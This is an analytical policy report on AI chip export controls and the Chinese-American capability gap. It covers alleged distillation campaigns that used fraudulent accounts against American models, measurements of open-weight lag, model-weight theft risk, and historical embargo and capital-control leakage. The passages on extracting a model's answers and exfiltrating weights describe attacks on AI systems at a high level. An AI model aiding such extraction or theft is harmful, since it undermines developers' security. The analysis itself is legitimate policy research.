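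At the peak, the Alibaba-linked accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day each, but automated programming tools can also make hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic bases its attribution on other evidence, including network addresses, payment patterns and account data that it matched to named staff. It says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is the most persuasive detail, because a varied group of ordinary customers would be unlikely to switch together so fast. But outsiders can't inspect the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls.

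The three security agencies go further than Anthropic. They call distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development and think Beijing probably knows about it. Their advisory contains some odd errors. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download and learn from. These errors are a reason for caution about the advisory's details, though they don't refute the accusation.

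Moonshot has received the most attention because K3 was so good. In July, the Trump administration accused it of illegally using Anthropic's technology. Beijing replied that Chinese AI had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, saw no evidence for the US claim. On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation about a campaign that began in early July. It linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, offered no hard evidence for the link.

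Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, replied on 21 July that K3's gains came from original design, not distillation. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his technical claims. A new training algorithm supposedly gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as older ones get from 40 trillion, which halves the cost. Moonshot also says that K3's design makes it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI who attacked K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. His concession deserves some weight because he works for a rival.

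The dates also limit how much Claude Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Fable 5, which first became available on about 9 June. Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July. Five weeks is long enough to improve a model in the last stage of training, but far too short to build a 2.8-trillion-weight model from scratch.

When *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June letter, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who said that distillation was common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge of using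 fraudulent accounts.

American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the late summer, which created a natural test of how much Chinese developers relied on it. For about two months those developers released mostly small, fast models, and sceptics concluded that they had lost their source of answers from American models. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. The commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) calls it the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The launch is evidence against total dependence, but it can't show how much distillation helped, because the defences may not have blocked all of it and Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier.

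### Measuring the gap

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that puts old and new models on one scale. Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

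The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. A measurement just before the next Chinese release will therefore always show a longer gap than one just after it. Moonshot had also been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that date gives 52 days. Willison also reports that K3.1 Pro scored slightly above Fable 5.1 on another index from the same testing firm, which would probably make the gap shorter still.

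For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months. The group used a version of its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number, and compared the top open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models in the same way. Epoch AI published the result on 16 October, a week before K3.1 Pro went on sale, so the date and the model may explain part of the difference from Raschka's figure.

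Two government institutes have also tested Chinese models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with specific American models. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian company noze, dates GLM-5.2 to June, so CAISI's comparison can be converted into a gap in months.

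| Measured by | Area | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
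| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

CAISI found a smaller gap in cybersecurity than in general ability, but comparing Raschka and Epoch AI suggests the opposite. So it is too early to say that Chinese models are especially weak at hacking. A six-month lag also offers little reassurance, because Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

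The measured gap may depend more on the choice of tests than on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. A test also stops showing differences between models once they all get nearly full marks.

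A gap in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability, which can grow while the gap stays the same if the leading models improve faster. Raschka's best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that closed models had reached 177 days earlier. Closed models took 84 days to gain the 14 points from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's, then gained another 31 points in the next 93 days to reach 368. K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Ergo and three months behind the best closed model, but it trailed the closed model by more than twice as many points as it led Ergo.

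All these figures compare public models. Raschka warns that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

### What a small gap can't prove about leaks

Large leaks of restricted chips to Chinese developers could explain a small capability gap, but so could efficient training and distillation. Suppose, for illustration, that a three-month gap has a 60 percent chance of appearing if leaks are large and a 40 percent chance if they are small. Someone who initially thought large and small leaks were equally likely should then raise their estimate of the chance of large leaks from 50 percent to only 60 percent after seeing the gap.

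GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Z.ai says that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and that every improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to follow instructions and solve problems. The three security agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. Better methods, copied answers and more computing power for reinforcement learning would all show up as improvements in post-training, so the test scores don't show which of them were responsible.

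Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if the follower improves faster than the leader. If Moonshot halves its training costs and publishes the method, American developers can halve theirs too. Knowing what is possible gives a follower a more lasting advantage, because it can skip many of the experiments that failed for the leader.

American export controls do not limit Amazon's chip purchases, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. The gap evidently depends on money, staff and priorities as well as chips, so evidence of leaks has to come from shipments, contracts and data centres, such as the foreign ones where Alibaba and ByteDance rent Nvidia chips.

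### Why chips still matter when models are close

A test score describes one copy of a model, but a company's chips limit how many copies it can run. With 10,000 H200s, a company could hold about 500 copies of a model as large as K3. With 100,000, it could hold about 5,000, enough to serve ten times as many customers or set ten times as many AI agents to work on its own software. Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions two days after K3's launch because demand was close to the limit of its cluster.

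Computing power also limits research. Suppose that testing one idea takes 1,000 H100s for a week and that one idea in 50 works. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s can test 100 ideas a week and will find, on average, two that work. A laboratory with 10,000 will find one every five weeks. The smaller laboratory can keep up for a while by copying the larger one's discoveries. Its shortage of chips will hurt most if it tries to take the lead, because it will then have to make discoveries of its own.

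Many dangerous uses need only one copy of a good model, which supports the argument that chips no longer matter. A small team looking for flaws in a rival government's software may need just a few servers. For such uses, the gap in capability is more informative than a count of chips, and chip controls offer little protection once the model is public.

### The control on model weights

For a short time, the United States planned to control the models as well as the chips. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to any country. American developers sometimes need to keep their models in foreign data centres to serve customers there. BIS worried that each copy abroad increased the risk of theft, even in an allied country, and wanted to use licences to set strict security conditions.

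BIS never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster lists the category for model weights among the parts the bureau formally removed in November 2026. There is therefore no evidence of how well the control would have worked. It would not have stopped distillation, which copies a model's answers. Its main benefit would have been better protection for American weights stored abroad.

Weights are harder to contain than chips because they are only a file. A copy of K3 at one byte per weight is 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive or cross an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second in a little over six hours. Because the file is so large, a developer can slow copying by limiting how fast data may leave its servers. At a thousandth of that speed, copying would take about 260 days, giving security staff much longer to notice it.

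A partial failure also does much more damage with models than with chips. If officials stop 90 percent of smuggled chips, China gets only the other 10 percent, but if a developer stops nine of ten attempts to steal a model, the tenth thief gets the whole model and can copy it freely. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

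Stolen weights lose their value faster than smuggled chips. An accelerator smuggled into China can train new models for years, while new closed models have recently surpassed their predecessors within months. A thief who wanted to keep up with the leading developers would have to steal repeatedly, and each theft would give the victim another chance to discover how the thief got in.

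## Comparing with trade embargoes and tariff wars

Some earlier government attempts to keep goods away from a rival or make them more expensive are better documented than the AI chip controls have been so far. Four of them can serve as base rates for how much leaks in roughly comparable cases: the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, American limits on computer exports in the 1990s, American tariffs on Chinese goods since 2018, and the sanctions on Russia since 2022.

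### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) on which technologies to withhold from communist countries. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* describes CoCom as the primary Western export control organisation between 1949 and 1990. The controlled goods included computers, chipmaking equipment and machine tools with both civilian and military uses. Each member licensed and policed its own exporters, and the members often disagreed. *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno, 1990) found that American officials generally wanted broader and deeper restrictions than their allies.

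The best measurements of the leak came from the Soviet side. In 1981 a KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave Western governments detailed papers on how Moscow acquired foreign technology. Soviet weapons designers requested Western hardware and documents, and a commission recorded which requests the collectors had fulfilled. Western analysts therefore had the buyer's own records, which nobody has for AI chips.

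The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reported that about a third of Soviet requests for Western technology succeeded each year. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) put the figure at half over the five years from 1976 to 1980. The two figures are compatible because a request that failed in one year could succeed in the next. The Soviets themselves estimated that about 70 percent of what they acquired was under Western export controls.

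These figures indicate a large leak, but they count requests, not quantities, and a request might be for a single blueprint. Soviet officials also had reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors. The panel judged that the worst losses came through espionage, which export controls do little to stop.

Smugglers of the period worked much like those in recent AI chip cases. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly had more than 75 companies at one point. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven powerful American computers, which he tried to send to the Soviet Union in 1983. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some got through.

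American officials disagreed with the panel about how much this helped the Soviets. The Pentagon claimed in its paper that they had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics. The panel found them 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology, with no sign that they were catching up. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so the panel is probably the better guide. The panel argued that getting a few advanced chips doesn't enable a country to make them, because production depends on the factory and its staff. It made an exception for "keystone equipment", machines that produce large quantities of other hardware. Even that equipment had limited benefit, since the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment by the early 1980s and the panel still saw no sign that they were catching up.

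The most famous CoCom breach involved keystone equipment. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, supplied four milling machines for $17.4 million in 1981. The machines could cut large submarine propellers smoothly by moving along nine axes at once. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987), the rules allowed exports of machines with only two. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, similarly misdescribed the computer controls. Toshiba Machine supplied four five-axis machines in 1983 for another $10.7 million.

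Accounts differ on how the deal was discovered. An employee of a Japanese trading firm may have exposed it after trying to blackmail the others involved, or the Pentagon may have noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The scandal became public in 1987, six years after the first sale. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody could isolate the machines' effect. Soviet intelligence had also obtained Western acoustic equipment for making submarines quieter. But even the lowest estimate is about 36 times the price of the machines, so the price of smuggled goods can be a very poor measure of their importance.

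### American limits on computer exports in the 1990s

The United States also limited exports of powerful computers, which weapons designers and codebreakers wanted. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, much as they now use TPP. Buyers could get around these limits mostly by lawful means, because ordinary computers kept getting faster. According to Washington Monthly, exporters had needed a licence for any computer above 12.5 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a common office machine. By mid-1993, computer firms were about to mass-produce machines with chips that reached 200 MTOPS.

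The government raised its separate, higher limit for supercomputers from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS in September 1993. By 1996, civilian buyers in China and Russia could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and by early 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already warned that progress in computing had made fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete.

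Buyers could also link ordinary machines together. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. In theory, ten machines with 200-MTOPS chips would reach the 1993 supercomputer limit. In practice they would do less because they had to wait for data from each other, though the delay hardly mattered for some tasks.

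Counting illegal shipments would have missed most of this, so Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, looked for the speed below which computers could not be controlled. According to a 1998 summary by the GAO, Congress's audit office, they found that trying to control computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, become increasingly ineffectual and damage the credibility of the whole system.

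Their follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), tested three premises behind such a control: important military applications need the machines, a hostile country is able to pursue those applications, and the machines have features that make control possible. A threshold can work only if it falls between the performance anyone can buy and the performance the application needs. If a weapons simulation needs 10,000 MTOPS and ordinary machines reach 7,000, a threshold can still be set between the two. Once ordinary machines reach 10,000, no threshold can keep that simulation out of reach, however well customs enforces it.

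### How mirror statistics work

For the two more recent episodes, researchers could use trade records. Most cross-border sales should appear twice, as an export in the seller's country and as an import in the buyer's. Economists call the comparison of the two records mirror statistics.

Suppose that in a normal year Germany records $100 million of engine parts exported to Kyrgyzstan, and Kyrgyzstan records $105 million of imports. The import figure is higher because it includes insurance and freight. Germany then bans sales to Russia. The next year it records $300 million of exports to Kyrgyzstan, but Kyrgyzstan records only $120 million of imports. At the old ratio Kyrgyzstan should have recorded $315 million, so $195 million is missing. The lorries cross Russia on the way, so the obvious explanation is that many of the parts stayed there.

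The change in the ratio is better evidence than its level, because two countries' records rarely match exactly even when everyone reports honestly. Some goods are still in transit at the end of the year, and customs officers may classify the same product differently.

The method detects only goods that one country records as exports and the other doesn't record as imports. If a trader in Kyrgyzstan declares the parts on arrival and then sends them to Russia, the German and Kyrgyz figures agree. Investigators would have to look for a matching rise in Kyrgyz exports to Russia, but those records may be incomplete because the two countries share a customs union.

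### Tariffs on China and the route through Vietnam

A tariff taxes trade instead of forbidding it, but it gives traders a similar reason to disguise where goods come from. By the end of 2019, the United States had imposed new tariffs on about $350 billion of Chinese imports. Vietnam's annual exports to the United States roughly doubled, from $49 billion in 2018 to $102 billion in 2021. The economists Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor found that Vietnam gained almost half of the share of American imports that China lost between 2017 and 2022. Vietnam also bought much more from China.

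Suppose Vietnam's imports of Chinese chairs and chair parts rise by $100 million and its exports of chairs to America rise by $130 million. Traders may have put "Made in Vietnam" labels on Chinese chairs and kept $30 million. A new factory may have bought Chinese parts and paid Vietnamese workers to assemble them. Or Vietnamese families may have bought the Chinese chairs while a local factory sold its own to America. In all three cases, China's exports match Vietnam's imports, and Vietnam's exports match America's imports. Only the first is evasion, but national totals can't show which one happened.

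Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, in *Exports in Disguise?*, separated the cases with records of individual shipments. For each narrowly defined product and each quarter, they calculated:

Rerouted share = the smaller of (imports from China, exports to the US) ÷ exports to the US

The narrow product definitions exclude most assembly, since parts and finished chairs usually have different codes. To account for local consumption, the researchers repeated the calculation for the whole country, each province and each firm.

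| Imports and exports matched within | Rerouted share of exports to the US, 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| One province | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| One firm | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Wool yarn shows why the national figure for rerouting is too high. In 2021 clothing makers in two provinces used most of the yarn that Vietnam imported from China, while a Swiss-owned factory in a third province made most of the yarn that Vietnam exported to America. The national calculation counts this as rerouting. The firm-level calculation is probably too strict, because one company can import goods and a nearby partner can export them. The researchers prefer the provincial figure, which attributes 8.8 percent of the growth in Vietnam's exports to rerouting, compared with 21.1 percent under the national calculation. Value added in Vietnam accounts for 39.8 percent of the growth, and imported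 parts and materials account for the rest.

Even the provincial measure was already 5.8 percent in 2018, when the tariffs were only starting, so it probably includes some ordinary trade. It also misses goods that cross a provincial border. But other evidence supports the conclusion that most of the growth was real. Malesky (2024) cites studies that found more investment, more jobs and higher wages in the Vietnamese industries making the goods that America had taxed, whereas relabeling takes few workers. The Maritime Executive's *Vietnam is winning the trade wars* reports that Vietnam's exports to other markets recently grew by about as much in a year as those to America, and selling to other markets doesn't help an exporter avoid American tariffs.

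The NZIIA's *Made in Vietnam or a backdoor for Chinese exports?* reports that American trade also shifted towards Mexico. National totals are ambiguous there in the same way, and import records were similarly unclear about Megaspeed's AI servers.

### Sanctions on Russia and the trade in chips

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries banned nearly 40 percent of the "varieties" that Russia had been importing, where a variety is a product from a particular country, such as German bearings. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs records to measure the effect. Imports of the banned varieties fell by 60 percent compared with those still allowed, but total imports of the affected products fell by only 31 percent, because rerouting and substitution made up for about half of the loss. Most of the extra goods that came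 through friendly countries had been made in other countries.

The sanctions still hurt Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports, cutting their revenue by 14 percent on average. But the sanctions failed in an important way, because the researchers found no fall in imports of the critical components that go directly into weapons.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares exporters' and importers' records of goods sent through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Before the war in Ukraine, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports of certain vehicle parts worth 89 to 110 percent of what European exporters had declared. In 2022 the ratio fell to 30 percent. Across the three countries, more than $2 billion of goods declared as exports were missing from import records in 2022, and again in 2023. Traders set up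 these routes within two to four months, but the extra trade through the three countries replaced less than a tenth of Europe's lost direct exports to Russia. China and Turkey played a much larger part in replacing those exports.

Estimates of chip leakage to Russia depend on whose trade records one believes. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) compares exporting countries' records with Russian customs records for the types of chip that Russian weapons need most. In the exporters' records, sales to Russia fell to between a third and a half of their pre-war level. In the Russian records, imports rose from $50–150 million a month in early 2020 and 2021 to $200–300 million for much of the period after late 2022. The Russian figures are more believable because the importers broke no Russian law, while traders in Hong Kong risked American sanctions.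 C4ADS counted about $528 million of microelectronics shipped to Russia through Hong Kong in the first half of 2023 alone.

Russian records may have become less reliable since then. TechSpot reports that officially, Russia imported 37,000 computer processors in 2024, down from 537,000 in 2023. But one Russian computer maker said it bought more than 120,000 in 2024.

This problem also affects the most recent estimate. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of imports of 50 types of war-critical goods had fallen by more than half. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent. The estimate relied on exporters' records, with only partial data for Hong Kong, so the real fall may be smaller, especially for chips.

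Prices rose, by amounts that depend on the goods and the comparison. CEPII (2025) found a 12 percent increase for Russian imports in general. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the average price of goods from the three transit countries rose by about 70 percent, partly because traders sent more expensive products. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for war-critical goods. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war. Kossek and Stewart found that the value of Russia's chip imports rose while their weight fell slightly. Russia was therefore spending much more for roughly the same quantity.

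### What recurs

| Episode | Goods | Main way round | Measured leak | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Computers, chipmaking equipment, machine tools | Espionage, front companies | About half of Soviet requests met, 1976–80 | Soviet records |
| Computer limits | Powerful computers | Faster ordinary machines, clusters | No count, but control judged unworkable below 7,000 MTOPS | Study of what buyers could easily get |
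| Tariffs on China | Most Chinese goods | Relabelling in Vietnam | 8.8% of the growth in Vietnam's exports to the US | Shipment records |
| Sanctions on Russia | Industrial, military and luxury goods | Hong Kong, China, Turkey, Central Asia | About half of the lost imports | Russian customs records |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because each is a share of a different quantity. The Russian figure comes closest to the leakage share because it compares what got around the ban with what the ban removed. But it is not an estimate for AI chips, and it includes substitutes that Russia could legally buy elsewhere.

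Leaks usually grew with time. Rerouting through Vietnam began to increase three to seven quarters after a tariff announcement and peaked after the eleventh quarter. The Russian routes opened much faster, probably because the buyers were more desperate. A trader who evades a 25 percent tariff saves at most 25 percent, but a ban puts no limit on what a buyer will pay. The low Vietnamese figure is therefore a poor guide to leakage of AI chips, which sellers in China have offered at five to six times the American price.

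After the European Union banned the transit through Russia of goods with military uses in February 2023, missing shipments of those goods declined compared with other goods, although they did not stop. Goods that normally need bank finance were also less likely to take the indirect routes, since banks check their customers. This is encouraging for controls on AI servers, because few companies can buy them in bulk without credit.

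In each case, a few intermediary countries handled much of the diverted trade and had a strong economic incentive to continue. In 2022 the extra Western exports to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan were worth 8 to 11 percent of those countries' GDP. Pressure on such a country can close a route, but traders can move to another. Russian suppliers in Hong Kong replaced sanctioned companies with new ones, and some customs records later listed their shipments under Malaysia, Vietnam or other countries.

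In Russia, controls raised costs before trade volumes recovered, and many volumes never did. By contrast, smuggled AI chips cost little more than legal ones in some 2024 deals, and prices became very high in 2026, after enforcement and demand had both increased. The early AI controls may have been unusually easy to evade because sellers could ship to much of Southeast Asia without a licence.

### Where the comparison fails for AI chips

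A Chinese developer can use an AI chip that stays in Malaysia, whereas the Soviet navy needed Toshiba's milling machines in Leningrad. Mirror statistics would not detect this use, because the server arrives at its declared destination and stays there. China appears to rent more computing power abroad than smugglers have brought in, so base rates from trade in goods will understate how much computing power it can get.

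The small number of manufacturers has the opposite effect. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, notes that the world buys nearly a trillion chips a year, most of them cheap parts for cars, appliances and other equipment. Ukrainian investigators found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, and such parts can pass through several distributors before anyone asks where they are going. A handful of companies design AI accelerators, and one manufacturer makes nearly all of them. A government can supervise those companies much more closely than thousands of electronics dealers. But this helps only if the companies and the server makers they supply are honest. Few companies could make nine-axis milling machines either, and CoCom failed to control those machines because one of the companies lied.

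AI chips are also more useful in large clusters than separately. A missile may need only a few dollars' worth of processors, while the 32,000 H100s for a large training run would cost almost $1 billion. If a smuggler delivers 50 chips to each of 20 buyers, none of them can build a serious training cluster. A small leak therefore does less damage to the control on chips than to the one on Toshiba's milling machines, where eight units may have been enough to defeat it. Smuggled chipmaking equipment is more like the milling machines.

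The clusters of the 1990s show the risk of relying too much on this. The RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered can run many separate copies of a finished model, yet they fall below the American threshold, as ordinary computers once did. If ordinary cards keep improving while the threshold stays where it is, the range in which the control can work will shrink again.

Rapid progress also reduces the relative value of chips that leak. Suppose the best chips double in speed every two years. A chip that reaches China two years late is half as fast as the best, and a quarter as fast two years later. Smugglers have to keep delivering new chips to maintain a buyer's position, whereas a milling machine can cut quiet propellers for decades. Even a delay therefore has some value for the United States. Old chips do stay useful, however, as the rising price of A100 servers in China shows.

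Finally, an AI model is much easier to copy than anything the earlier embargoes covered. The Soviets copied an Intel processor and even imitated its part number, but they still had to manufacture every unit. If one Chinese laboratory trains a model on smuggled chips and publishes the weights, no other laboratory in the country has to smuggle chips to train the same model.

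## Comparing with capital controls

Capital controls are a closer comparison for rented compute than trade embargoes are, because a bank can send a billion dollars abroad without shipping anything through customs. Many governments have tried to control such transfers, and economists have spent decades measuring how well they succeeded.

### How money gets round the controls

Capital controls are rules, taxes or fees on financial transactions that treat foreigners differently from residents. *Capital Controls* (Klein 2012) distinguishes administrative controls, such as bans and approval requirements, from market-based ones, such as taxes and compulsory deposits. Governments restrict inflows to prevent a lending boom or a rise in the currency that would make their exports expensive. They restrict outflows mostly to keep savings from leaving the country in a crisis.

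Companies can hide transfers of money in ordinary trade. Suppose a country bans its residents from moving savings abroad. An exporter there sells machinery for $1 million but writes an invoice for $800,000, and the buyer pays the other $200,000 into the exporter's account in Singapore. Mirror statistics will show a gap of $200,000 if the buyer declares the true price to its own customs officers, but no gap if both sides declare the false price.

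A company that isn't allowed to borrow from foreigners can set up an offshore subsidiary to borrow for it. The subsidiary sells bonds abroad and sends the money home as an investment in its parent, which the rules may allow.

Investors can also relabel a flow by buying a different asset with the same returns. In October 2009, Brazil put a 2 percent tax on foreigners' purchases of shares and bonds. Foreigners could avoid the tax by buying depositary receipts, which are certificates traded abroad that represent Brazilian shares. The government taxed the issue of those receipts a month later, according to the chronology in *Capital Controls* (Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2011). In October 2010 it raised the tax on bonds to 6 percent and closed a loophole for the deposits that back derivatives trades. BIS responded to the A800 and H800 in much the same way, but took a year to do so.

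Finally, borrowers can turn to lenders whom the rules do not cover, such as the local branch of a foreign bank.

### Changing the mix without changing the total

Most studies of capital controls cover one country, and their definitions of success differ. Magud and colleagues put the results of more than 30 studies on a common scale. They checked whether each study found that controls reduced the volume of flows, shifted the mix towards longer-term money, eased pressure on the exchange rate, or gave the central bank more freedom to set interest rates. A yes scored 1, a no scored −1, and a question the study did not address scored 0. In a second version, they multiplied each score by 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how rigorous the study's statistics were.

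The weighting can change the sign of the average. If one rigorous study finds that controls reduced volume and two descriptive ones find that they didn't, the simple average is −0.33, but the weighted average is (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.27.

The review found that controls on inflows changed the mix of flows and gave central banks more freedom, but did not seem to reduce the net volume. Chile had the best record. From 1992 it made anyone who borrowed abroad deposit 30 percent of the loan at the central bank for a year without interest. At an interest rate of 6 percent, tying up $30 of a $100 loan costs $1.80. That adds 7.2 percentage points to the annual cost of a three-month loan, 1.8 points to a one-year loan and only 0.36 points to a five-year loan. Lenders therefore had more reason to lengthen their loans than to avoid Chile.

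For controls on outflows, Magud and colleagues found little systematic success outside Malaysia, which in effect outlawed transfers of its currency abroad in 1998. Their own rankings weaken this conclusion, because Thailand and Spain did better than Malaysia at reducing the volume of flows, although those rankings rest on just two and three studies. Eleven of the studies of inflows concern Chile, so the good results for inflow controls also depend heavily on one country.

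A finance minister worried about sudden withdrawals may be satisfied if capital controls lead to a safer mix of loans. The United States wants China to have less compute, so changing the mix of chips and cloud access helps only if the new mix is less useful. Switching from H100s to H20s made training harder, but switching from buying chips to renting them does not.

### Gates and walls

Klein compares long-standing controls, which he calls walls, with temporary ones, which he calls gates. He recorded whether 44 countries restricted inflows of five kinds of financial asset in each year from 1995 to 2010. China and India had walls, while Brazil and Chile had gates.

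| Group | Countries | Average income per head | Country-years with controls on at least four of the five assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16 | $27,054 | 0% |
| Gates | 18 | $17,387 | 15% |
| Walls | 10 | $4,902 | 93% |

Klein expects temporary capital controls ("gates") to be easier to evade than long-standing ones ("walls"), because people in countries with gates already know how to use foreign financial markets. Gates also cover fewer assets, which leaves more substitutes, and the government may not yet have built the reporting and surveillance system that walls need. It may also impose the controls too late.

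When Klein compared countries at similar income levels, nearly all the differences between economies with walls and the rest disappeared. Before that adjustment, economies with walls grew by 4.6 percent a year on average, against 2.7 percent for the rest, and their private debts rose more slowly. But they were also much poorer, and poor countries often grow faster. The main difference that remained after the adjustment was in sudden surges of foreign money. Between 2000 and 2010, emerging economies with walls had a surge in 12 percent of years, compared with 26 percent for other emerging economies.

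These results are only indirect evidence about leaks. A control could keep out every forbidden dollar and still have no effect on growth. Klein also recorded only whether a control existed, so a 1 percent tax counts the same as a ban. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Kristin Forbes pointed out that countries may enforce identical rules with very different rigour. Governments also tend to close gates when money is already flowing in heavily, which can make the gates look ineffective. Klein tried to limit this problem by comparing each year's outcome with the previous year's controls.

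The success stories in Magud and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether walls work better than gates. Chile, their example for inflows, had a gate. Malaysia, their example for outflows, had a wall against inflows, so its officials may already have had the staff and records to enforce a new ban.

The chip controls began as a gate, with few products covered and few inspectors abroad, and later revisions have mostly broadened their coverage. If Klein's reasoning is right, less may leak once surveillance is in place than the early leaks suggest.

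### How much lending moved to foreign branches

The best measurement of a financial leak comes from bank capital requirements, a related kind of rule. They make banks fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Capital costs more than borrowed money, so a bank that has to hold more of it tends to lend less. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studied Britain between 1998 and 2007, when the Financial Services Authority set a separate requirement for each bank, from 8 to 23 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

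The authority's requirements applied to 104 banks, including the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. They did not apply to 173 foreign branches, which are legally part of a bank abroad and answer to its home regulator. When the authority raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, growth in that bank's lending to businesses fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points.

To see whether branches filled the gap, Aiyar and colleagues matched each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries. A simple comparison of their lending would mislead, because a strong economy raises lending by both. So they used only the part of the regulated banks' lending that moved because the authority had changed a requirement. For each 1 percent that regulated banks cut, branches lent about 3 percent more. The average branch was only a fifteenth the size of the average regulated bank, but there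 were more branches:

Leak = 3.0 × (£0.63 billion ÷ £9.5 billion) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

The branches therefore replaced about a third of the lending the rule removed. Aiyar and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. The fraction depends on how many branches a country has, so it isn't a usable estimate for AI chips.

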